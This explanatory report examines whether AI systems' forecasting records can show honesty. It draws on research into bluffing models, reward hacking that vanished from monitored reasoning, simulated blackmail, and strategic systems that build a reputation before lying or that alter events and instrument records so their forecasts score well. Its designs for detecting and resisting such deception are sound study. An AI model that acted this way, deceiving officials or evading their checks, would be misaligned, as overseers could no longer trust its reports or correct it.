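AI judges may not follow this arithmetic. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) reports a test in which language models had to decide, from a record with some verified rounds, whether a source of information was honest. Three large models reliably lowered their trust when a check failed, but raised it only sometimes when a check passed, depending on irrelevant details such as which letter stood for "honest". The models had to answer without reasoning aloud, and each figure comes from one set of 64 simulated worlds. Officials with a record to interpret can still do the calculation themselves.

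### Surprise checks

A strategic system has to guess which answers the officials will be able to check, and it may guess wrong. Suppose it wrongly expects to go unchecked on one question in ten, and lies on one in five of those. The officials then catch it on 2% of all questions, and the chance that it gives 200 clean answers is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 0.018. An honest system would give 200 clean answers for certain, so a clean record multiplies the odds in favour of honesty by about 57, which raises the officials' odds from three to one to about 170 to one.

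All of this evidence comes from questions the system misjudged. If it reveals its dishonesty on only 0.1% of questions, it still has a 0.82 probability of giving 200 clean answers, and those answers raise the odds that it is honest only from 3 to 1 to about 3.7 to 1. The number of clean answers needed to multiply the odds by 20 is roughly 3 divided by that rate, which is about 150 at 2% and about 3,000 at 0.1%.

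The officials can raise the rate by choosing questions whose answers look impossible to check. Normally no one can establish whether a dam's wall has a hidden crack, but engineers who are about to demolish a dam will soon see inside it. The officials can ask about that dam along with fifty others, as long as the system doesn't know about the demolition. They could also install instruments that aren't mentioned in any document the system reads.

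*The figure of 0.018 assumes that a single check exposes any lie.* That is roughly right for a flat statement that the wall has no crack, but wrong for a probability, because one outcome does not show that a stated probability was false. Suppose an honest system would say 90% on a surprise question and mean it, while a strategic one would say 90% but believe 70%. If the event happens, the odds that the system is honest rise by a factor of only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. If it doesn't, they fall by a factor of three. An honest system would need about 35 surprise questions, on average, to raise those odds by the same factor of 57.

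If surprise questions make up 2% of the total, that means asking about 1,700 questions. This is enough only if the officials know which questions were the surprises and score them separately. If they pool all the questions, a strategic system's 90% forecasts come true 89.6% of the time, and telling this apart from 90% takes about 47,000 questions. The officials should therefore record the surprise questions in a sealed list before asking them. Even then, a system that gives coarse but calibrated reports would pass.

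Instead of relying on surprise, the officials can announce that they will check one answer in ten and draw lots to choose which ones only after the system has replied. Suppose the system also earns a reward of *b* per unit of stated probability *p* for sounding reassuring, as in the earlier example of the dam's operator. The score counts only with probability *c*, so the system minimises *c*(*p* − *q*)² − *bp*, and its best report rises from *q* + *b*/2 to *q* + *b*/(2*c*). With *b* = 0.04, it exaggerates by 2 percentage points if the officials check everything and by 20 if they check one answer in ten. Multiplying the score of each checked answer by ten brings the exaggeration back down to 2 points.

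Lotteries suit questions that take a lot of work to check, such as those that require drilling into a wall. They don't help with questions that nobody can ever check, because the system can tell that those questions will never be drawn. Surprise checks have a similar limit, since they provide evidence only about questions that the system couldn't distinguish from the ones checked, and a more capable system can distinguish more of them.

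### When a reputation is worth spending

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a related problem in economics, in which a person must decide whether to trust a human adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, which can support long-term arrangements without a binding contract. But an adviser with bad motives also benefits from behaving reliably, because he can build a reputation and then exploit it.

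A case with two questions shows when such an adviser waits. Suppose a hostile system gains *g*₁ if it lies on the first question and the officials believe it, and *g*₂ if it does so on the second. Telling the truth earns it nothing. The officials discover a lie on the first question with probability *d* and ignore the system from then on. The system is still in service for the second question with probability *k*. It will certainly lie on the second question if it gets there, because nothing comes afterwards. So its expected gains are:

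- if it lies on the first question: *g*₁ + (1 − *d*)*k* *g*₂
- if it tells the truth on the first question: *k* *g*₂

The system does better by telling the truth first when *dk* *g*₂ > *g*₁. With a 50% chance of discovery and an 80% chance of staying in service, the second lie has to be worth more than 2.5 times as much as the first. If lying about a road closure is worth 1 to the system and lying later about an evacuation is worth 10, the system tells the truth about the road. If the second lie is worth only 2, the system lies immediately.

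Better checking makes this system more willing to wait before lying. With a 10% chance of discovery, it would lie about the road, since 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 is less than 1. Raising the chance to 50% gets the officials an honest answer about the road, but it also makes the hostile system behave exactly like an honest one, so they can't tell from the answer which of the two they have. Judges should therefore prefer different tests depending on whether they want good behaviour or want to learn about the system's motives.

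If the stakes never rise, the hostile system gains nothing by waiting, however many questions follow. It may as well lie from the start, when its lies do the officials the least harm. Waiting benefits the system when much more suddenly depends on a single answer. Officials can prevent some of these jumps by requiring other evidence before any very large decision, but events such as a dam beginning to fail will still cause others.

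Concern for its reputation deters a system from lying only when the lie might be discovered. A lie about an unresolvable claim has no chance of being discovered, so the condition for telling the truth fails however high the later stakes are. The system can therefore lie about such claims from the first day without risking its reputation.

### What training experiments have found

Whether a real system is honest or strategic depends largely on what its training taught it. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied small language models that had to make one claim nobody would check and another that a program could verify. In one task, the model judged whether a short computer program was correct. If it answered "buggy", it had to supply an input on which the program failed, which a checker then tested. If it answered "correct", it got a fixed reward without any check, because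 in practice tests cannot show that a program is right.

On a buggy program, the model can bluff by answering "correct" and get a certain reward *b*, or it can try to find a failing input, which earns a reward *r* with probability *p*. Bluffing has the higher expected reward whenever *b* is greater than *pr*. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that training would preserve honesty when *pr*/*b* is above 1 and tend to destroy it when the ratio is below 1. They tested this in seven conditions, which also included logic problems and school mathematics, where the certain reward was for answering "I don't know".

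No training run above the threshold of 1 ended in collapse, meaning that the model gave the honest verdict in at most 20% of the cases where bluffing was possible. Below 1, runs collapsed unless the model improved at the checked task fast enough to make honesty the better-rewarded choice again. To isolate this effect, the experiment compared real checks with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the same average rate. In nine matched pairs below the threshold, all the lottery runs collapsed, while five of the runs with real checks ended honest and two were undecided.

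Apparently, the models whose honesty collapsed could still tell true cases from false ones but had learned to stop reporting the difference. Before the training began, the researchers fitted a probe, a simple formula that reads a model's internal activity, for one set of logic problems. In ten collapsed models, the probe still ranked a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one 92% to 99% of the time. But its readings had drifted, so with the original cutoff it classified between 55% and 98% of the false cases as true, in line with the models' bluffs. Officials who relied on a fixed cutoff would have missed many of these cases.

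In another run, a model trained only on buggy programs soon identified 92% of them. But by the thirtieth training step it also called every correct program buggy, although it had previously recognised 80% of them as correct. The habit of answering "buggy" had carried over to correct programs. A judge who checked only buggy programs would have seen the high accuracy and missed this failure.

These results show that a model can learn to bluff when its trainers reward claims without checking them, as a developer does when it rewards reassuring answers. They don't show what a model does with uncheckable questions if nobody ever rewards it for answering them in a particular way. Testers could examine this more directly by rewarding honest answers only on checkable questions, then asking about facts that they know but appear to the model not to know.

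Google observed a different effect in a small training run that was not part of any released model. The training penalised the model when its written reasoning showed signs of "reward hacking", meaning shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent during the run, while features of the solutions that suggested shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

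If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, with silent ones rising from 11 to 46 and open ones falling only from 89 to 80. The pressure changed what the model wrote where the penalty applied, and the underlying behaviour got slightly worse. One small run can't show how common this is, but the comparison run is convincing evidence that the penalty caused the change.

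The clearest evidence on how good behaviour spreads comes from a study of misconduct more generally. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 in invented situations where it could misbehave to reach a goal, for example by blackmailing someone, and it did so in 22% of them. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. Adding the AI's ethical reasons to the examples reduced it to about 3%, and using a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

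Training on a different set of examples, in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on these examples also did best overall in a separate, broader audit. Training on situations like those in the test can reduce misconduct in the test without reducing it elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training.

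This gives the officials a reason to ask how a system with a good forecasting record was trained. If the developer rewarded it for its scores on resolvable questions, the record resembles Sonnet 4.5's result on the blackmail test. If it forecasts honestly as a by-product of quite different training, the record is better evidence of a general habit of honesty. The officials would need the developer's help to find out which is true.

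Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. This is evidence that improvements in honesty can spread beyond the cases used to produce them. But a benchmark can only contain cases that somebody knows how to score, so even the new cases were ones in which a lie could be detected.

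What a system writes is also becoming less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of AI models, has turned towards monitoring those workings directly, partly because models may be doing more of their thinking outside their written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

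Christiano proposed looking inside the model as one remedy, and Flint made it his main demand. The bluffing experiment shows that a model's internals can still reveal the truth when it bluffs. Looking inside is the most promising source of evidence about claims that never resolve. But researchers can test a probe only on questions whose answers they know, and must then assume it works equally well on the others.

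## Can a prediction come true because it was announced?

A forecast can change the probability of the event it predicts because people read it and act on it. Researchers call this performative prediction. Suppose a newspaper's AI system announces that a bank will probably suffer a run, in which so many customers withdraw their money that the bank can't pay them all. Customers who read this rush to withdraw, which makes a run more likely. If the system instead announces that the bank is safe, most customers leave their money there. A forecast can also make the event it predicts less likely, as when the dam warning prompts officials to prevent the failure.

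The proof that a proper score rewards honesty doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that forecasts don't affect events. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. Most later work on scoring makes it too.

It is also harder to say what an honest forecast is, because the system's belief about the run depends on the number it announces. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, count a forecast as honest if it equals the event's probability once the forecast is public. Such a forecast is self-consistent, which mathematicians call a fixed point. For example, a system is honest if it announces 50% knowing that the chance of a run will then be 50%.

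### The honest forecast can score worst

Suppose that when the system announces a probability *p*, the true probability of a run becomes 0.1 + 0.8*p*. Then 0.5 is the only forecast that matches the probability it produces, since 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5.

| Announced chance of a run | True chance after the announcement | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
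| 75% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

Lower scores are better, and the honest forecast of 50% scores worse than any other the system could make. The expected score is still (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), where *p* is the announced probability and *q* is the true one, but the system can now shrink the second term by announcing a forecast that makes the outcome more certain. Announcing 50% gives an expected score of 0.25, all of it from the second term. Announcing 100% makes the event 90% likely, which gives an expected score of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10.

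The logarithmic score has the same flaw. The reports that score best under it are about 96% and 4%, but announcing 96% makes the true chance about 87%.

If the newspaper covers 100 such banks and a system forecasts a run on each with 100% certainty, about 90 will have runs, compared with 50 if the system is honest. The dishonest system will get a much better Brier score. A calibration check would expose it, because its 100% forecasts come true only 90% of the time. A judge who looked only at the average score would think it was the more skilful forecaster.

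### How far the best report strays from the truth

In this example, the true probability moves by 0.8 percentage points for every point in the announcement. This ratio is the forecast's influence. Most forecasts probably have much less influence, but that doesn't restore the incentive to be honest. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper score, there are cases with weak influence and exactly one self-consistent forecast in which some other report scores better. They also show that if the relationship between announcement and event is picked at random from a broad class of smooth relationships, the best-scoring report has zero probability of being self-consistent, leaving aside reports of 0% and 100%.

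As with the dam operator's reward for reassuring reports, a slight misreport barely reduces accuracy. But it also shifts the event's probability, which improves the score in direct proportion to the shift, so some misreporting almost always raises the overall score.

For yes-or-no questions under the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring report and the true chance is at most the influence times the report's distance from 50%. Suppose the influence is 0.2 and the self-consistent forecast is 70%. The best-scoring report is then about 77%, which raises the true chance to about 71%, so the system overstates the chance by about 5 points. With an influence of 0.2, the gap can't exceed 10 points.

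Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible outcomes, where the forecast's influence on those outcomes was randomly generated. Across 948 runs, the best-scoring report had an average error of 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors. Overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7 gives an error of about that size. These are toy models, and nobody has measured how strongly real AI forecasts influence most of the events they describe.

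A sharp threshold can do much more damage. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast is self-consistent, because a forecast of 90% triggers the care that lowers the risk to 20%, and a forecast of 20% doesn't trigger it, so the risk stays at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, the highest number that doesn't trigger the care. Its expected Brier score is 0.13, while anything higher scores 0.41 or worse. A system that optimized only for its score would announce 70%, and 90 of every 100 such patients would die instead of 20.

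### Better scores and audits

If the judge knows an upper limit on the influence, they can design a score for yes-or-no questions that keeps the best report as close to the truth as they like. Oesterheld and colleagues do this with scores whose stakes grow exponentially as the probability rises. Suppose the influence is at most 0.8 and the judge wants the report to be within one percentage point of the truth. A small misreport that costs the forecaster one cent when the true probability is 50% then costs about $6,000 when it is 67%. An AI system trained this way might forecast badly near 50%, where mistakes barely change its score. Every score that achieves the guarantee has such lopsided stakes. For questions with three or more outcomes, no proper score can keep the best report arbitrarily close to the truth.

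Another possibility is to punish misreports directly. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models an audit that fines the misreports it catches and is more likely to catch larger ones. Under a strictly proper score, no finite fine makes the honest report the best one unless the honest probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. The expected fine barely rises for small misreports, so a small enough misreport still gains more in score than it loses in expected fines.

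Audits do reduce the exaggeration. In the case with an influence of 0.2 and an honest forecast of 70%, an expected fine equal to the squared misreport lowers the best report from 77% to 72.5%, and a fine of five times the squared misreport lowers it to 70.7%. The example where honesty scored worst falls under the 50% exception, so any expected fine above 0.6 times the squared misreport fixes it completely by making 50% the best announcement.

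Chan shows that the incentive disappears if the forecaster gets a fixed salary and only the audit depends on its report. But the auditor then has to know what the system should have reported, and officials who knew that wouldn't need the system. Chan concedes that a false forecast may look as plausible as the true one, and that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

### Several forecasts that would all come true

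Self-consistency is not enough to make a forecast harmless, because an event can have more than one self-consistent forecast. In a bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, announcing *p* makes the true probability

*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

The subtracted term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of these forecasts is accurate if the newspaper prints it.

Suppose 100 banks are in this position. If the system announces 10% for all of them, about 10 will suffer runs, and if it announces 90%, about 90 will. Either way it is perfectly calibrated and has an expected Brier score of 0.09. If the system makes only self-consistent forecasts, its score gives it no reason to prefer one to the other, so even a slight preference for some other reason could decide whether about 80 banks suffer runs. Comparing the forecasts with what happened would not reveal the problem.

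The system would be honest in both cases under the narrow definition. It would not meet Bengio and colleagues' stricter definition if a preference about the banks decided its answer. The bank run is a good argument for the stricter definition, at least when forecasts are public.

A system that optimizes only for its Brier score will announce that a run is certain, which is worse than announcing either 10% or 90%. That announcement makes the true chance of a run 94.6% and gives an expected score of 0.054, where lower is better. The best expected score it can get by reassuring people is about 0.078, from announcing a chance of roughly 3%. The Brier score therefore rewards the system for causing the run.

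Open-ended questions give a system more room to influence the outcomes it predicts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that a system free to choose its own wording may pick the wording that makes its answer come true. Asking for one probability at least limits the system's choice to a number.

### Do AI predictions change what people do?

Some evidence comes from four experiments with 1,305 people, reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026). The experiments used a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were fixed before the participant chose, so taking both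 boxes always earned $1 more than taking only Box B.

In the larger of the two box experiments, between 42% and 45% of participants gave up the dollar when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 15% when they believed a random device had filled the box. Across both experiments, the fictitious AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39, with a 95% interval from 2.45 to 4.70.

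Predictions from human experts can have the same effect. In written scenarios such as a job interview, people made the equivalent choice in 27% of cases when an AI had supposedly predicted it, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when nobody had.

In the last experiment, 201 people played five rounds and learned the prediction after each one. The "AI" predicted the same choice every time, yet its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. Naito and Shirado interpret this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. The rise came from participants whom the AI always predicted to take both boxes. They found Box B empty in every round, so a simpler explanation is that they had an ordinary financial reason to start taking both.

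These experiments are good evidence that belief in a prediction can change a choice. They don't measure how much a published probability would influence bank customers, who would see the forecast before acting and also worry about how other customers might react to it.

### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

Researchers often discuss remedies in terms of AI "oracles", systems that can act only by answering questions. Proposals for dealing with performativity go back years, but *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) still lists it among the fundamental issues with oracles.

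Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle", which earns a score only for answers that nobody reads. After the system answers, a random draw occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic scorer applies a proper score once the outcome is known. Otherwise, people read the answer and the system's reward is zero whatever happens. The system gains nothing by influencing readers, so its best answer is the true probability of the event if nobody reads the forecast. In the bank example, that is the chance of a run if the newspaper prints nothing.

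One test used 26 fictional companies whose profits ranged from 0 to 25 when no forecast was published. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 and the system published a forecast of 6, the company earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The self-consistent forecast, which would have come true once published, was 10.5. A small neural network trained only on cases where the forecast stayed hidden learned to predict profits in those cases with almost no error, but its published forecasts stayed wrong.

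The drawback of this design is that readers get an accurate forecast of what would have happened if they had never seen it. An investor who wants to know what the company will actually earn needs 10.5, not 6. For warnings, though, this is often the right kind of forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that people want predictions of risk to prove false because someone acted on them. A counterfactual oracle can warn officials that the dam will fail if they act as they would have without the forecast, but they have to ask separately whether lowering the reservoir will be enough.

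This design also requires many questions to build a track record. If the draw hides one answer in 100, the system must answer 8,400 questions to produce the 84 scored ones needed to notice that it says 90% when it believes 70%. Officials also have to do without the hidden answers, one of which might be the warning about the dam. They would do better to hide answers often on unimportant questions and rarely on urgent ones, although the system could then be careless about the urgent ones with little effect on its score.

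Several other conditions have to hold. The system must not be able to manipulate the automatic scorer, and the question must be precise enough for a machine to settle. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test it even when nobody has read the answer. When an answer goes unread, officials must also not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first would predict this and forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer.

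*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* suggests a version in which answers are hidden only in the system's internal model. The system answers as if nobody would read it, and people then read every answer. No answers are lost to the draw, but nobody observes what would have happened if an answer had gone unread, so a judge has no outcomes to compare with the forecasts. The idea does not depend on rewarding the system. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, argues that a simple sequence predictor can also answer counterfactually.

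A more basic problem is that training may not produce a system that thinks this way. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that counterfactual oracles are safer only to the degree that they make a system ignore the consequences of its answers. Nobody yet knows how to train a system to do that, and it is unlikely to happen by default.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider letting people read every answer but restricting the system to a short list of safe answers. This limits manipulation through long, persuasive text, but it doesn't help with the bank, where "yes" alone might start the run. They accept that the worst questions for this design are those where giving an answer makes it likely to be true.

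### Making forecasters compete

Sometimes a forecast affects events only through one decision-maker, such as the hospital. The hospital can then ask for a separate forecast for each option, so that each forecast accounts for what the hospital does. An honest system would give the patient a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. The hospital would give the care, and the system's expected Brier score would be 0.16.

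But the system can do better by claiming that the chance of death *with* extra care is 95%. The hospital then withholds the care, so nobody finds out that this forecast was false. The system is scored only on its accurate forecast of 90% without the care, for an expected score of 0.09. Hudson reports that Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. With one forecaster, no score that treats all outcomes alike lets a decision-maker rely on always choosing the best option.

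Hudson shows that using two or more forecasters can remove the incentive to steer events towards a more predictable outcome, if each one's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others. These rewards always add up to zero. Making the outcome more predictable improves every forecaster's score equally, so it doesn't change anyone's reward.

The hospital also needs a rule for when the systems disagree. Believing the most favourable forecast for each option works. Suppose system A honestly predicts that extra care would reduce the risk to 20%, while system B predicts 95%. The hospital believes A and gives the care. A's expected penalty is 0.16 and B's is 0.72, so A wins by 0.56. If both predict 95%, the hospital withholds the care and the systems tie, but either could win by 0.56 if it switched to the honest forecast of 20%. Exaggerating the benefits of a bad option also fails,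 because the hospital would choose that option and an honest rival would score better.

Hudson proves that honest forecasting by everyone is an equilibrium under this arrangement, meaning that no forecaster gains by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker picks the best option. A second theorem shows that among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. Developers would therefore have to introduce such competition deliberately, because ordinary scoring is unlikely to produce it.

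In a toy experiment, Hudson trained neural networks to forecast the results of eight possible actions for a simulated user who chose among them. The training rewarded ordinary networks for influencing the choice. These networks steered the user towards predictable actions, so they became more accurate about the action the user took but less accurate overall, and the user's results stopped improving early. With networks trained on the zero-sum score, both overall accuracy and the user's results kept improving. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation that a network had already learned. One version, which trained the network against a slightly altered copy of itself, did this faster than removing the reward for influence.

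The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. This condition is hard to meet when the officials' best system has no equal, because its only well-informed rival may be a copy of itself. Copies can meet the condition, and in the experiment the method still worked when altered copies disagreed slightly. As in other comparisons of rivals, the systems could still collude. If both would rather the hospital withheld care, they can both predict 95% and tie, just as they would if both were honest.

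Forecasts about the options not taken are less reliable, because a forecaster gains nothing by lying about them but also loses nothing if the lie is modest. The decision-maker can make honesty strictly better for the forecaster by sometimes choosing at random among options it considers acceptable, though it will then sometimes take a worse one. The options also have to be specific. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, the system can still influence the choice of dish. More specific options make a longer list, but Hudson shows that a search that keeps halving the list can find the best of 1,024 options in ten comparisons.

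The bank run doesn't fit this scheme well, because thousands of customers react separately and no single person can compare the options and carry out the best one.

### Training that ignores a forecast's effects

A system has a reason to influence events only if its training or selection rewarded it for doing so. In *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson study training that moves each forecast towards the observed outcome while treating that outcome as given. This training does not reward the system for making an event easier to predict.

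When the true probability of a run is 0.1 + 0.8*p* and a system first announces 90%, runs happen 82% of the time. If it then announces 82%, runs happen about 76% of the time, and the forecasts keep falling towards the honest 50%. In the example with three self-consistent forecasts, the same process ends at 10% if the first announcement is below 60% and at 90% if it is above. Either final forecast is honest, but whether the bank is likely to survive depends on where training happened to begin. The intensive-care example has no self-consistent forecast, so the process would keep moving back and forth across the 70% threshold.

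Training on historical data also doesn't reward a model for influencing events, because the model can't change the past. But that reward can return in less obvious ways. Treutlein and Hudson mention reinforcement-learning methods that reward a forecast for its overall score, including the part it earned by changing the event. A developer can unintentionally create the same reward by trying many training settings and keeping those with the best live scores.

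Bengio and colleagues would rule out all of these. In their "consequence-invariant" training, the objective, the updates and the choice between versions of a model must not depend on what happens when people use the model's predictions. The model learns from a fixed dataset. Developers may add later events to the data for a future model, but only as ordinary records of what happened.

Such a predictor can still forecast its own effects. For the bank, separate software would ask it how likely a run is if the newspaper announces 10%, then 60%, then 90%, and would find that each answer matches the announced figure. The software would then choose among the three by following written rules that people can inspect, presumably settling on 10%. This doesn't remove the power to decide what happens to the bank, but it moves that power from the model to rules that someone has to defend.

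If no forecast is self-consistent, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the software could choose the one that comes closest. This works badly in the intensive-care unit, where the closest forecast is 70%. That forecast is 20 points from the truth, and announcing it leaves patients without extra care. Their design also includes a check that withholds an answer if announcing it would be much more harmful than staying silent. But if the hospital gives no extra care by default, announcing 70% is no worse than silence, so the forecast would pass the check. It would be safer to give the hospital both conditional forecasts, 90% without extra care and 20% with it, which a predictor with no stake in the decision has no incentive to distort.

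Bengio and colleagues make the ban on rewarding consequences precise by imagining a swap of future events that the model's starting assumptions treat as interchangeable, and requiring training to work the same way after the swap. Their example is a number that moves up or down one step at a time, with odds that depend on the forecast. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number towards +5 from every starting point, because it would have to steer equally towards −5. It could still steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image, so the symmetry rules out many hidden goals but not all.

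The proposal is a set of requirements, not yet a working system. Its safety theorem assumes that training doesn't happen to favour dangerous predictors for some other reason, and Bengio and colleagues leave open exactly how the formal symmetry relates to the plain ban. The proposal would make models less useful mainly because developers give up live feedback. A model could learn about the effects of its own announcements only from small staged cases or from records in the next model's dataset.

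Officials who use track records to choose between systems can recreate the incentive that such training removes. Suppose they compare two systems on public forecasts of bank runs with an influence of 0.8, where a lower score is better. The honest system scores 0.25, and one that always announces that a run is certain scores 0.10. If officials keep the system with the better score, they keep the one that causes runs, even if no one trained it to influence events. They can avoid this by scoring the systems on past events or on forecasts that stay sealed until the outcome is known.

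## Could a system act on events or records to make its forecasts come true?

Sealing a forecast keeps readers from reacting to it, but doesn't hide it from the system that made it. If that system can also act on events, it may be able to make its prediction come true. Outcome manipulation means acting on an event, or on the record used to settle it, so that a forecast scores well.

Suppose the officials let the dam system operate the spillway gates and also ask it each month how likely the road below the dam is to flood. If the system runs the gates as usual, the chance of a flood is 50%. It can report 50%, or it can report 100% and then open the gates until the road floods.

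### Where control pays most

An honest forecaster that gives an event probability *q* expects a Brier penalty of *q*(1 − *q*), even if that probability is exactly right. A system that decides the outcome and predicts it with certainty gets a penalty of zero. Full control therefore lowers the expected penalty by *q*(1 − *q*), which is largest when an honest forecaster would be most uncertain. The reduction is 0.25 when the honest probability is 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%.

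A system that correctly predicts a flood with certainty earns the same score as one that correctly predicts a dry month with certainty, so a system that aims only to maximize its score will bring about whichever takes less effort. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a similar problem with advice in *Decision Scoring Rules*. If an expert recommends an action and earns a Brier score for predicting its result, the expert will prefer an action that is certain to end badly over a better one whose result is uncertain.

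A system with only slight influence over events gains most by making likely events a little more likely. Raising an event's probability from 80% to 90% lowers the expected Brier penalty by 0.07, compared with 0.01 for a rise from 50% to 60%.

A system gains most from interfering if it plans to do so before it makes its forecast, because it can then forecast the outcome it intends to cause with certainty and avoid any penalty. If it has already filed a forecast of 50%, it will receive a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens, so it has nothing to gain by interfering. If it has filed 90%, making the event certain lowers its expected penalty from 0.09 to 0.01. Officials can weaken the motive by collecting forecasts before they tell the system what it will control, although this won't help if the system can guess.

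A system that controls the outcome scores like a perfect forecaster. If it floods the road in half the months and predicts each month's result with certainty, its calibration error is zero and its discrimination is as high as possible. A calibration check would expose the system that predicted bank runs with certainty, but not one that makes all its predictions come true.

### Changing the event and changing the record

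When the system opens the gates, the road floods and the forecast comes true. The system probably believed the forecast, since it knew what it was going to do. It was therefore honest under the narrow definition, and the test did not misjudge its honesty. But the record no longer shows foresight, and officials who rely on it will be disappointed when they ask the system about events it can't control, such as earthquakes.

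The system could instead leave the dam alone and alter the instruments. Suppose it tells the officials that seepage will stay below the safe limit, although it believes the opposite, and then changes the gauge's readings to match. The false forecast then scores as well as a true one. This is worse for a test of honesty, because the system has lied and the officials' own records support the lie.

The wording of a question can hide such a lie. Good forecast questions name the source that will settle them, for example "Will the gauge read below the limit on 1 June?" A system that intends to alter the gauge can sincerely answer "yes", and the officials will mistake its prediction about the gauge reading for information about the dam.

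### Bettors who changed the outcome

Prediction markets provide evidence about whether people respond to this incentive, because a trader who can change an outcome can bet on it first. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*, the historian Jamie Pietruska describes attempts to tamper with weather records at almost every stage. In 1871 the New York Times reported that speculators betting on rainfall sometimes blocked the pipes. In the 1920s gamblers offered American weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify hourly temperatures, and in St. Louis they altered the figures while messenger boys carried them to the newspapers. The Weather Bureau responded by asking newspapers to reject any report with erasures.

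A recent case involves a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris that Polymarket used to settle bets on the city's daily high temperature. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the readings jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April 2026 and by 5°C on the evening of 15 April, and each spike set the high for that day.

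NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one anonymous trader bet $119 on the temperature for 15 April and made a profit of $21,398. Polymarket pays $1 per winning share, so the trader's price of about 0.6 cents per share implied a probability of about 0.6%. The bet was 20 times the trader's usual size. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other weather station in the area had recorded the temperature spike, and the trader later deleted the account.

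The French weather service, Météo-France, filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering. It told DL News that it was relying on physical findings from one of its instruments and an analysis of the data. The police were still investigating when NPR reported the story. Forum users had suggested a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer, but nobody had established what happened or shown that the trader was responsible. The evidence of tampering with the sensor is still strong, because a real rise in temperature should have reached the other stations.

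Traders can also change the event itself. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start, and nothing otherwise. Someone who holds the contract can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push the price above where it started.

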